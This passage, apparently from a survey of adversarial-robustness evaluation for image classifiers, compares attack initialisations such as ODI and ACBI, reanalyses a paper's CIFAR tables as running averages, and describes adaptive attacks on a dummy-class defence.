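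To isolate the effect of leaving the ball, Pan and colleagues kept the limit at ε throughout and changed nothing else. Accuracy on six models rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points, which made it equal to the accuracy under AutoAttack or up to 0.09 points higher. Leaving the ball therefore explains why the attack beats AutoAttack, but the attack uses less computation for a different reason. It must have abandoned most of the surviving images early, because it averaged only 65 backward passes per image on the best CIFAR-10 model, where nearly three quarters of the images survived and a single target takes 150 steps. Pan and colleagues mention a rule that would do this by retrying only images that the previous attempt brought close to the class boundary.

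They also asked whether the extra successes were luck. On one model, Constraint Relaxation had broken 18 images that AutoAttack hadn't, so they ran AutoAttack on these images with 100 different random seeds. It failed every time on 10 of them and succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs on the other eight. More random restarts of AutoAttack would thus have found some of the missing examples and probably not the rest. (The test is one-sided, because Pan and colleagues picked the images on which their own attack had succeeded.)

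Eight CIFAR-10 models appear in the tables of both papers. On seven of them, robust accuracy under A3 and under Constraint Relaxation differs by at most 0.06 percentage points. On the eighth, Geometry, it is 59.53% under A3 and 59.12% under Constraint Relaxation. Because the two attacks choose their starting points so differently, their agreement suggests that better starting points would lower measured accuracy only slightly further on most models of this kind, though both attacks could still miss the same adversarial examples.

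### Starting from the end of another search

An attack can also start where a previous search with a different loss stopped, as Margin Decomposition does. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a simple version, in which PGD starts from the unaltered image and changes its loss partway through. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average compared with a single loss, and combining cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it by 1.39 points.

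*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into more stages. The first lowers the probability of the true class. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's result and tries to raise the probability of the strongest wrong class by lowering that of one of the other high-ranking classes. With 100 steps in total, the attack goes through five stages twice, with ten steps per stage.

On four CIFAR-10 defences, SDM with 500 steps broke an average of 4.23 percentage points more images than APGD with ten restarts of 50 steps. The staged starts don't explain the whole difference. On one of the defences, APGD broke 49.37% of the images and SDM broke 54.43%. The older Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no stages and uses a loss close to the margin loss, broke 53.70%, so most of the gap on that model seems to come from the loss. Liu, Hu and colleagues found the split into stages by trial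 and error and warn that it may need adjusting for new models.

### More restarts, longer runs or better starts

A fixed budget of gradient steps can go into more restarts, more steps per restart or a better choice of starts. Results on the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, taken from Gowal and colleagues and from Tashiro and colleagues, show how much each is worth:

| Attack | Restarts × steps | Total steps | Robust accuracy |
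|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step size | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.06% |
| PGD, tuned | 10 × 20 | 200 | 45.18% |
| PGD, tuned | 180 × 1,000 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| PGD from ODI starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| PGD from MultiTargeted starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.33% |
| MultiTargeted throughout | 180 × 1,000 | 180,000 | 44.05% |
| PGD from ODI starts, tuned | 20 × 150 | 3,000 | 44.00% |

With 400 steps and ODI starts, PGD did slightly better than tuned PGD with 180,000 steps from random starts. On this model, no realistic number of random restarts makes up for poor starts. But the table also shows that ODI's advantage in the equal-budget test came partly from a weak baseline. Tuned PGD reached 45.18% with half the steps, which reduces ODI's lead from 1.61 points to 0.73.

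Tashiro and colleagues say their tuned attack needs a fiftieth of the computation that MultiTargeted does, and the step counts in the table give a sixtieth. Both figures overstate the difference. Gowal and colleagues found that MultiTargeted stops improving as restarts and steps increase, so it would probably have come close to 44.05% with far fewer than 180,000 steps.

It is less clear whether to prefer restarts or longer runs, as Gowal and colleagues acknowledge. Their rule of thumb is to tune the loss and the step size with a single restart, then add as many restarts as the compute budget allows. Very short runs are inefficient for attacks that need time to shrink their steps. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that when APGD's steps were divided among five or ten restarts, its results levelled off only after 500 steps in total.

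Some researchers now cut the number of steps to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from AutoAttack without FAB, with 40 steps instead of 100 and a quarter of the test images. The argument is that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and that more steps hardly help against the others. This holds for most images, but the differences between good attacks come from the few images on which they succeed late, and models can differ in how many of those they have. Using a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 2,500 images, also adds a standard error of about one percentage point to the estimate for the full set.

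For an adversarially trained model, a sensible way to divide 1,000 to 3,000 steps per image is 10 to 20 restarts of 100 to 150 steps, with a shrinking step size and a new ODI direction each time. If the first few restarts break many more images than PGD from random noise did, the gradients near the original image are probably misleading. It is then worth recording the successful directions, as ADI does, and adding an attack with a different loss. The number of restarts matters more on models that are far from linear within the ball, such as the MNIST model. Even with ODI, Tashiro and colleagues needed 1,000 restarts of 1,000 steps to get the best result on that model, 88.13%.

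## Using the last linear layer to choose the starting point

Yang and colleagues proposed absolute classification boundaries initialisation (ACBI), which, unlike ADI, does not need successful restarts to learn from. It uses the trained classifier's existing weights and relies on the last layer being linear. Although the boundaries between classes are curved in pixel space, they are flat in the space of that layer's inputs, and the distance to each one has an exact formula.

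### Flat boundaries in front of the last layer

Call the last fully connected layer the linear head, and everything before it $f_h$. The classifier then works in two stages:

$$v = f_h(x), \qquad z = Wv + b$$

The function $f_h$ reduces the image to a list of numbers, the representation vector $v$. The matrix $W$ has one row of weights $w_k$ for each class, and $b$ has one constant for each class. In WRN-28-10, a wide residual network that many CIFAR-10 defences use, $v$ has 640 entries, so each logit is a weighted sum of 640 numbers plus a constant.

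The model prefers class $i$ to class $j$ if

$$z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot v + (b_i - b_j) > 0$$

The points where this difference is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if $v$ has two entries and a plane if it has three. Each pair of classes has its own hyperplane, so $K$ classes have $K(K-1)/2$ hyperplanes, which is 45 for CIFAR-10 and 4,950 for CIFAR-100.

Only $K-1$ of the hyperplanes involve the true class $y$, and an attack succeeds as soon as $v$ crosses one of those. The signed distance from $v$ to the boundary with class $k$ is

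$$D_k(v) = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert_2}$$

The distance is positive while the true class scores higher than class $k$, zero on the boundary, and negative once $v$ has crossed the boundary. Yang and colleagues give the same formula but explain the sign backwards, writing that a negative distance means $v$ lies in the true class's region. This doesn't affect the algorithm, because it lowers the distance.

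A small example shows why the distance can matter. Take three classes, of which the first is correct, a vector $v = (1, 1)$ and a head with no constants and these weights:

| Class | Weights | Logit | Gap to the true class | Length of the weight difference | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | (2, 1) | 3.0 | | | |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.9) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.61 | 0.28 |

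Class 2 is the runner-up, but its boundary is more than four times as far away as the boundary with class 3. The weights of class 2 are so similar to those of the true class that $v$ has to move a long way before the order of their logits changes. An attack on the margin loss starts by pushing towards class 2, while ACBI starts with class 3.

### The algorithm

With a usable inverse of $f_h$, an attacker could pick a vector just across the nearest boundary and compute an image that produces it. But operations such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and max pooling (which keeps only the largest of several values) discard information. Many images share the same $v$, and some vectors don't correspond to any image in the ε-ball. ACBI therefore approaches the boundary by gradient descent on the pixels:

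1. Draw a random point in the ε-ball.
2. Run the classifier and compute the distance to each of the $K-1$ boundaries of the true class.
3. Pick the class $m$ with the smallest distance.
4. Move every colour value by a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers $D_m$, and clip the result to the ε-ball.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, then run an ordinary attack from the point reached.

In symbols, the move is

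$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} D_m(v^t)\big)\Big), \qquad m = \arg\min_{k \neq y} D_k(v^t)$$

Yang and colleagues set $\eta = \varepsilon$, as in ODI. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The lengths $\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert$ depend only on the weights, so the program can compute them once per model.

To illustrate this, they trained a small network on four MNIST digits with only two entries in $v$, so that they could draw the boundaries as lines. They then attacked it with ten steps of the basic iterative method, which gradually moved the points from their own region into a neighbouring one. The points closest to a line were the easiest to push across.

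### Directions in the space of v

Several attacks that look different on paper turn out to take nearly the same step once the head is split off. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the entries of $v$ with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient of any combination of logits is $J^\top u$ for some direction $u$ in the space of $v$, so every one of these methods moves the image by

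$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(J^\top u)\big)$$

They differ only in how they choose $u$. The third column gives the direction in the three-class example, with the weights $(-0.6, 0.9, 0.2)$ as one possible random draw for ODI:

| Method | Direction $u$ | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ODI | $W^\top w$, with random weights $w$ | (−0.05, 0.81) |
| Targeted attack on class 2 | $w_2 - w_y$ | (−0.50, −0.10) |
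| Margin loss | $w_r - w_y$, where $r$ is the runner-up | (−0.50, −0.10) |
| Cross-entropy | $\sum_{i \ne y} p_i (w_i - w_y)$ | (−0.72, 0.36) |
| ACBI | $(w_m - w_y)/\lVert w_m - w_y\rVert$, where $m$ has the nearest boundary | (−0.83, 0.55) |

All these directions are combinations of the rows of $W$, so on a CIFAR-10 model with 640 entries in $v$, they lie in a space of at most ten dimensions.

The table also shows how close ACBI is to the margin loss. Dividing by the length $\lVert w_m - w_y\rVert$ affects only the choice of class. Like ODI's normalisation, it does not change the step. When the runner-up also has the nearest boundary, as it always does with two classes, an ACBI step is identical to a margin-loss step of the same size.

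An evaluator can estimate how often ACBI will pick a class other than the runner-up by comparing the lengths $\lVert w_y - w_k\rVert$ across the wrong classes. If the runner-up's logit is 2.0 below the true class's and the next class's is 2.3 below, the next class has the nearer boundary only if its weight difference is more than 1.15 times as long as the runner-up's. If all the lengths are within a few per cent of each other, ACBI will nearly always pick the runner-up.

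The margin loss can also switch classes during the attack. In the example, suppose the attacker can move $v$ freely and pushes it straight towards the boundary with class 2. After $v$ has moved by about 0.2, the gap to class 3 has fallen from 1.0 to 0.5, which equals the gap to class 2. Beyond that point class 3 is the runner-up, so the margin loss also targets it.

### Distance in v and distance in pixels

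A boundary that is close in the space of $v$ may be out of reach for the attacker. Suppose that in the example, changing the image can move $v$ only along the direction $(2, 3)$, so that $v = (1, 1) + s\,(2, 3)$ for some number $s$. The gaps to the two wrong classes are then

$$z_1 - z_2 = 0.6 + 1.3s, \qquad z_1 - z_3 = 1.0 + 0\cdot s$$

No value of $s$ closes the gap to class 3, although the boundary with that class is only 0.28 away. ACBI picks class 3, computes a gradient of zero and so does not move. The margin loss picks class 2 and lowers $s$, and the attack succeeds once $s$ is below −0.46. The random direction in the table would have raised $s$ and widened the gap to class 2.

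Real networks take images with thousands of pixels, so a gradient of this kind is unlikely to be exactly zero. But a milder form of the same problem occurs whenever the image influences some directions of $v$ more than others, because ACBI ignores this difference when it ranks the boundaries.

FAB (one of the four attacks in AutoAttack) and DeepFool, an older attack from 2016, measure the distance in pixels instead. They approximate each logit by a linear function of the image around the current point. If every colour value can move by at most $r$, the gap $z_y - z_k$ can change by at most $r$ times the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient, so the estimated distance to the boundary is

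$$d_k(x) = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_k) \rVert_1} = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert J^\top (w_y - w_k) \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the same as in ACBI, but the denominator now includes $J$. In the example, with $s$ as the only input value, the estimated distance is 0.6/1.3 = 0.46 for class 2 and infinite for class 3, so the ranking is correct.

DeepFool moves to the nearest of these approximate boundaries and then recomputes them, until the prediction changes. FAB also tries to stay close to the original image. At each step it computes the shift $\delta^t$ that would take the current point to the approximate boundary and the shift $\delta_{\mathrm{orig}}$ that would take the original image there, and combines the two results:

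$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big((1-\beta)\,(x^t + \eta\,\delta^t) + \beta\,(x + \eta\,\delta_{\mathrm{orig}})\Big)$$

The weight $\beta$ grows with the length of $\delta^t$ relative to $\delta_{\mathrm{orig}}$, up to a fixed maximum, and pulls the search back towards the original image.

ACBI's advantage is that it ranks the boundaries with less computation. Ranking every class by its distance in pixels requires the gradient of every logit, which takes ten backward passes per step on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100, while ACBI needs only one. Yang and colleagues consider linear approximations unreliable on large networks and see the exactness of their boundaries as an advantage. The boundaries are exact in the space of $v$, but ACBI has to reach them through $f_h$, using a gradient that gives only a linear approximation of $f_h$ around the current image.

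Distances in $v$ also depend on how the network scales the entries of $v$. Suppose the weights of one wrong class differ from those of the true class by 1 in the first entry only, and the weights of another differ by 1 in the second entry only. If the logit gaps are 0.6 and 1.0, the distances to the two decision boundaries are also 0.6 and 1.0. If we halve the second entry of $v$ for every image and double the weights that multiply it, all the logits stay the same, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the second distance is now 0.5, which reverses the order. Rescaling $v$ in this way doesn't change distances in pixels.

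The method also needs a single linear head. It doesn't apply directly to a defence that averages the probabilities of several networks, because the final scores are not a linear function of one vector.

LAFEAT (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) uses features from the network's earlier layers as well as the final logits. Liu and colleagues object that it requires training new modules for every defended model, which takes a lot of time and memory and is often impossible because an evaluator may not have the training data. ACBI avoids this training by using only the model's existing head.

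### What the published experiment reports

Yang and colleagues tested ACBI on 37 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models, with ε = 8/255. They ran PGD and FAB with and without it, using four restarts of 25 steps. The steps for finding the start counted towards the 25, so PGD with ACBI had five steps for the start and 20 for the attack. The CIFAR-10 results are for 1,000 randomly chosen test images, and all the results are averages over five repetitions.

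According to Yang and colleagues' tables, ACBI lowered robust accuracy on all 49 models with both attacks, by 0.68 to 15.89 points with PGD and by 0.04 to 4.08 points with FAB. They suggest the reductions are smaller with FAB because it already uses approximate class boundaries. However, they gave FAB only one step of ACBI instead of five, which could also explain the difference.

Another test on ten models varied the number of ACBI steps from zero to five and counted how many attack steps PGD needed on the images where it succeeded. The count fell as the number of ACBI steps rose. This is weak evidence for a better start, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the count includes the ACBI steps. If it doesn't, moving five ordinary attack steps into the initialisation would also lower the count. PGD could also succeed in fewer steps on average without succeeding on more images.

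### The CIFAR-10 figures behave like running averages

For CIFAR-10, the table lists ten defences on WRN-34-10, and their accuracies under PGD without ACBI are surprisingly similar, ranging from 60.91% to 62.59%. Liu and colleagues attacked nine of the same defences using PGD with the margin loss and the same number of restarts and steps, and their results range from 47.11% to 60.51%.

The clean accuracies suggest an explanation, because they don't depend on the attack. For TRADES, the table gives 86.87%, while Liu and colleagues measured 84.92%. But if each entry is the average of all the rows down to that point, one can recover the individual values. With $m_n$ as the printed figure in row $n$ and $x_n$ as the figure for that model alone,

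$$x_n = n\,m_n - (n-1)\,m_{n-1}$$

TRADES is the 19th row in this sequence and is listed at 86.87%, while the row before it has 86.98%. If these are running averages, the clean accuracy of TRADES itself would be 19 × 86.87 − 18 × 86.98 = 84.89%, which is within 0.03 points of the value that Liu and colleagues measured.

The calculation skips the rows for WRN-28-4 and ResNet-50, which come between the seventh and eighth models in the sequence. Including WRN-28-4 as the eighth row would give it a clean accuracy of 103.6%, so its figure can't belong there.

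The same calculation works for most of the table. Liu and colleagues also report clean accuracy for 25 of the models in the first 28 rows of the sequence. The printed values differ from theirs by 2.27 points on average and at most 4.72, while the recovered values differ by 0.41 points on average and at most 1.18. Random samples of 1,000 images have a standard error of about one point at this accuracy, so the recovered values agree about as well as anyone could expect.

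The pattern continues through the four WRN-34-20 models but fails for the two WRN-70-16 models, since the same arithmetic gives one of them an accuracy of 114% under FAB. The rows for those two models must have been produced differently.

This is a reconstruction from the printed figures, and Yang and colleagues don't describe their results as averages over models. An evaluation script that fails to reset its counters between models would produce this pattern. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper as a 2022 preprint. No corrected table or published code appears under its title, but either could exist elsewhere.

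Rounding limits how precisely one can undo the averages. Each printed figure can be off by up to 0.005 points, so a recovered figure can be off by up to $0.005\,(2n-1)$ points, which is 0.19 points for TRADES. The difference between two recovered accuracies can be off by twice as much, or 0.37 points.

Here are the recovered results for eight of the models (accuracies in per cent):

| Row | Defence | Clean, printed | Clean, recovered | Clean, Liu and colleagues | PGD, recovered | PGD with ACBI, recovered | Change in points |
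|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regularization | 90.58 | 90.58 | 90.84 | 74.09 | 61.48 | −12.61 |
| 3 | Neural level sets | 85.45 | 80.65 | 81.30 | 78.84 | 42.53 | −36.31 |
| 6 | DNR | 85.04 | 87.54 | 87.32 | 46.12 | 47.81 | +1.69 |
| 7 | OAAT (ResNet-18) | 84.34 | 80.14 | 80.24 | 56.71 | 57.55 | +0.84 |
| 9 | Feature scattering | 85.26 | 89.98 | 89.98 | 70.79 | 68.65 | −2.14 |
| 10 | Adversarial interpolation | 85.74 | 90.06 | 90.25 | 72.99 | 72.33 | −0.66 |
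| 18 | RLPE (WRN-28-10) | 86.98 | 89.36 | 89.46 | 63.11 | 63.88 | +0.77 |
| 19 | TRADES | 86.87 | 84.89 | 84.92 | 56.29 | 56.83 | +0.54 |

In the first 21 rows, rounding is too small to change the direction of any result. ACBI lowers accuracy on only four of these models, all in the table above, and raises it by 0.4 to 1.7 points on the other 17. From row 22 onwards, some differences are too small to tell their direction after rounding.

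The table shows a reduction for every model because two large early drops in accuracy dominate the running average. The changes on the first three models add up to −47.67 points. Accuracy rises on 14 of the next 16 models, but the average change over all 19 is still −1.98 points, which is the reduction listed for TRADES in row 19.

FAB gives a similar result. In the first ten rows, ACBI lowers the recovered accuracy on the same four models by 0.27 to 4.08 points and raises it on five others by 0.39 to 0.69 points. The change on the remaining model is within the rounding error, as are most changes in the later rows.

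The averages also account for Yang and colleagues' finding that ACBI helps more on smaller networks. They suggest that a larger $f_h$ is harder to optimise through, but the table lists small ResNet-18 models first, so the printed gain shrinks as it averages in more models. Even the printed figures contradict the trend for WRN-28-4, which is much narrower than WRN-28-10 but has a gain of only 0.78 points.

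The CIFAR-100 results support ACBI better. Treating them as running averages reduces the average difference between the first nine models' clean accuracies and those of Liu and colleagues from 2.4 points to 1.2, though the last two rows don't fit this reading. ACBI lowers PGD accuracy on all nine models whether or not the results are treated as running averages. The recovered reductions range from 0.7 to 4.7 points, and rounding can account for at most 0.17 points of each.

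### A better start or a better loss

The largest gain, on neural level sets, probably has little to do with the starting point. Yang and colleagues don't state which loss they used for PGD, but the recovered accuracy without ACBI is 78.84%. Yu and Xu measured almost the same accuracy, 79.12%, with the cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes on this very confident model, but only 40.07% with the margin loss. The recovered accuracies on feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are also close to earlier results with the cross-entropy.

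If PGD used the cross-entropy, then adding ACBI changed the loss as well as the starting point. ACBI's five steps use the logits directly, so they still have a gradient when the cross-entropy has none. On neural level sets, ACBI could have moved many images across a decision boundary before PGD began, or close enough to one for the cross-entropy to have a usable gradient again.

In Liu and colleagues' results for neural level sets, PGD with the margin loss left 40.26% accuracy from random starts and 40.23% from ODI starts. With a suitable loss, choosing between these starts changed the result by three images in 10,000. ACBI's recovered accuracy is slightly higher, at 42.53%, though the smaller image sample could account for that.

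The loss could also explain most of the improvement on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the first nine models, the recovered accuracy under PGD is 32.07% without ACBI and 29.09% with it. Liu and colleagues attacked the same nine defences using PGD with the margin loss, random starts and the same number of steps, and their average is 29.25%. The two groups' test samples differ, but changing the loss alone would apparently have lowered accuracy by nearly as much as ACBI did.

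The ODI results showed that the starting point matters on Regularization, but ACBI doesn't choose a good one. PGD with ACBI left 61.48% accuracy, compared with 19.73% for ODI starts combined with the margin loss. Averaging doesn't affect the ACBI figure, because it is in the first row. ACBI always chooses the start to reduce the gap between the true class and its target, which is roughly the opposite of what the successful ODI starts did on this model.

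ACBI did little better on the two other models with misleading gradients. It reduced accuracy only to 68.65% on feature scattering and 72.33% on adversarial interpolation, while A3 reduced it to 36.31% and 36.21%.

The small increases in accuracy on the ordinary adversarially trained models may arise because ACBI uses a fifth of the steps and probably sends every restart towards the same boundary. Random noise hardly changes the logits, so the nearest boundary usually stays the same. Each restart could instead target a different boundary, starting with the nearest and then the next nearest. This would combine ACBI's ranking with the variety of MultiTargeted restarts, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it.

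### An experiment that would separate the two

To find out what ACBI's starts are worth, an evaluator would have to change the start and keep everything else the same. Four versions of the attack are enough, each with 25 steps per restart:

| Version | Steps 1–5 | Steps 6–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Main attack, from random noise | Main attack |
| Runner-up | Towards the wrong class with the highest logit, step size ε | Main attack |
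| ACBI | Towards the class with the nearest boundary, step size ε | Main attack |
| ODI | In a random direction of the logits, step size ε | Main attack |

Each version should run once with cross-entropy as its main loss and once with the margin loss. All eight runs should use the same images, random noise and number of restarts, and the same rule for the step size in the main attack.

The runner-up and ACBI versions differ only in the division by $\lVert w_y - w_k\rVert$, so comparing their results shows its effect. It also helps to record how often they choose different classes. If they agree on 98% of the images at every step, the division can hardly affect the result, and the evaluator can stop the comparison.

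Comparing ACBI with the random version under each main loss separates the effect of the starting point from the effect of the loss. If ACBI lowers accuracy much more than the random version when the main attack uses the cross-entropy, but not when it uses the margin loss, its advantage comes from using the logits directly. If an advantage remains with the margin loss, that would be evidence that the starting point itself helps. On neural level sets, the existing results suggest that almost no advantage would remain.

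The test should include at least one ordinary adversarially trained model such as TRADES, one very confident model such as neural level sets, one with imbalanced gradients such as feature scattering, and a few CIFAR-100 models. A thousand images are too few, because the differences between good starting points on ordinary models are often about 0.1 percentage points, or one image in a thousand.

Even with the full test set, the two versions should be compared image by image. Suppose ACBI breaks 30 images that the runner-up version misses, and the runner-up breaks 18 that ACBI misses, for a net gain of 12 images, or 0.12 points. If the two were equally good, the net difference would vary by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$ images, so a gain of 12 is only 1.7 standard deviations and could easily be luck. Repeating the runs with new random noise would show whether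 the gain persists, but only new images or models would show whether it holds more generally.

Without such a test, it makes sense to use ACBI as an extra restart alongside ODI and targeted restarts, where it can't make the pooled result worse. Replacing other starts with it is harder to justify, because the recovered results suggest that it slightly weakened the attack on most of the CIFAR-10 models. An evaluator whose PGD still uses the cross-entropy should switch to the margin loss before trying ACBI, since the switch takes one line of code and needs no access to the head.

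## Adapting the attack when the defence changes the problem

ODI, ADI and ACBI change where the search begins, but the search still maximises the same loss. A better starting point helps only if raising that loss brings the image closer to being misclassified. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the 2020 study of thirteen defences by Tramèr and three colleagues, calls such a loss consistent. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even with a perfect optimiser, because the image with the highest loss in the ε-ball may be one that the defended model still classifies correctly. In that case, a better starting point only helps the attack reach that image sooner.

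The margin loss is consistent on an ordinary classifier because it is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. This may not hold when a defence adds a step after the logits, such as a detector or a rule that relabels some outputs.

### Deriving the attack from the design

An adaptive attack is designed for one defence. To build one, the evaluator lists everything the defence computes, from the pixels to the final answer, and compares this with what the standard attack differentiates. The evaluator then adds to the objective whatever the standard attack leaves out, so that the objective is high only when the whole defence gives a wrong answer.

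One of the thirteen defences, The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to each image and rejects the image if the gaps between its logits change too much. PGD does not account for the rejection step, and it makes the model so confident in the wrong class that noise changes these gaps by an abnormally large amount. Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation have the opposite problem, because their images lie so close to the class boundary that noise often changes the prediction.

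Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a clean image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an $x'$ in the ε-ball that minimised

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

An image with the same logits as an ordinary clean image also has ordinary confidence. The attack always fooled the classifier. The detector's developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of the attack's images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

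By 2020, nearly all defence papers tested adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The tests still fell short. Many defenders took an attack that had broken an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. The attacks that broke these defences were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, and used only known techniques.

### A dummy class for every real class

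Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, blame the requirement that an attacked image must get the same label as the clean one. Their method, DUCAT, doubles the last layer, so that a model with $K$ classes has $2K$ outputs and output $y+K$ is the "dummy" of class $y$. In the last stage of training on CIFAR-10, a clean image has a label with weight 0.75 on its true class and 0.25 on the dummy, while an attacked image has all its weight on the dummy. If a dummy wins at test time, the program replaces it with the matching real class:

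$$\hat y = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g \le K \\ g - K & \text{if } g > K \end{cases} \qquad\text{where } g = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,2K} z_k$$

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, traced the second gain to the replacement step, which AutoAttack ignores. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the logits are $(2.0, 1.0, 0.0)$ for the real classes and $(1.5, 0.2, -0.5)$ for their dummies. A standard attack moves the first logit to 1.2 and its dummy to 1.9. The ordinary margin loss is $1.9 - 1.2 = +0.7$, so the attack counts as successful. But the defence turns the dummy back into class 1 and gives the right answer. AutoAttack would also skip this image in its remaining attacks.

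The attack really succeeds when some output other than these two is the highest:

$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i \;-\; \max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) \;>\; 0$$

In the example this is $1.0 - 1.9 = -0.9$, so the attack is still well short of success.

DAWA's loss combines two cross-entropies, one for the true class and one for its dummy:

$$L_{\mathrm{DAWA}} = \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y\right) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y+K\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

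Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest logits, as in Yu and Xu's rescaled loss MIFPE, and the attack treats $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ as constants when it differentiates. The number $c$ sets how sharply the weight shifts to whichever of the two logits is higher. For the original six logits, with $c = 1$ and no rescaling, the derivatives are:

| Loss | True class | Its dummy | Other four outputs, added up |
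|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | −0.58 | +0.26 | +0.32 |
| DAWA | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.32 |

The attack raises logits for which the loss has a positive derivative and lowers the rest. Under the standard loss, 45% of the upward push goes to the true class's dummy, the one raised output that can't help the attack. DAWA lowers the logits of the true class and its dummy together.

When $c = 1/\Delta$, the gradient of this loss equals that of $-\log(p_y + p_{y+K})$, so DAWA is close to an ordinary cross-entropy that treats the true class and its dummy as one class. A hard switch works less well because, with a very large $c$, $\alpha$ is almost always 0 or 1, and the loss lowers one of the two logits while raising the other. Yu and colleagues found that the attack on their main model was strongest at $c \approx 2$ and weaker at $c = 100$.

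The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The figures without dummies are the ones that Wang and colleagues measured on the same architecture:

| Dataset and base training | No dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, DAWA, 100 steps | Dummies, DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 46.74 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
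| CIFAR-10, consistency | 47.72 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 25.02 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 25.39 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

The dummies therefore seem to have made all six models less robust, by about 7 to 17 percentage points. AutoAttack may slightly overestimate the robustness of the models without dummies, but on ordinary adversarially trained networks stronger attacks have lowered its estimates by only a few tenths of a point. DUCAT gains clean accuracy by giving up robustness, which is the trade-off it was meant to remove.

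The starting point played no part in this result, since DAWA starts from ordinary random noise. On the first model, it beat AutoAttack after three steps. MIFPE, with the same step-size schedule, momentum and 100 steps, left 65.14% robust accuracy on that model, compared with 32.01% for DAWA. Switching to a margin-type loss, which helps against many other defences, made the attack weaker. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses such a loss, left 73.03%, compared with 62.71% for PGD with cross-entropy. This is probably because a margin loss pushes only towards the highest other output, which is usually the dummy.

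The 58.61% and 29.52% figures may not have been measured on the same network. The AutoAttack and PGD results that Yu and colleagues list exactly match the three-run averages in the original paper, so they were probably copied. A chart in the same paper shows 56.80% for AutoAttack and 26.42% for DAWA, so the gap is about 30 points either way.

An evaluator could also keep AutoAttack and add a short wrapper to the model that replaces each pair of outputs by its maximum, $\tilde z_k = \max(z_k, z_{k+K})$. The model then has $K$ logits again, and the ordinary margin loss on them matches the success condition above exactly. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output isn't enough, but their results don't include this test. This test would show how much of the drop comes from correcting the attack's goal and how much from DAWA's particular loss.

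### Keeping the replacement step secret

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that a white-box attacker knows the architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not a step that runs outside the network. The operator could also shuffle the dummies so that outsiders don't know which one belongs to which class. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million pairings, but an attacker could find the right one by running a standard attack on a few images of each class and noting which dummy scores highest. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could infer the pairing from repeated queries, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

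They also tested whether an attacker could avoid the dummies by aiming at a random wrong class. Ten steps of this targeted attack left accuracy at 70.23%, compared with 65.10% for untargeted PGD, and they concluded that the untargeted attack was more dangerous. But aiming at a single random class is a weak attack on any model. The same targeted attack left accuracy at 73.02% on the network without dummies, 2.8 points higher than on the network with them, so the dummies gave no advantage against it.

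### Averaging over randomness

On a randomised defence, a step that suits one random draw may not suit the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Croce and Hein used in their version of AutoAttack for such models, follows the average gradient instead. If $r$ stands for the random choices, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

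The noise in this estimate falls with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many gradients.

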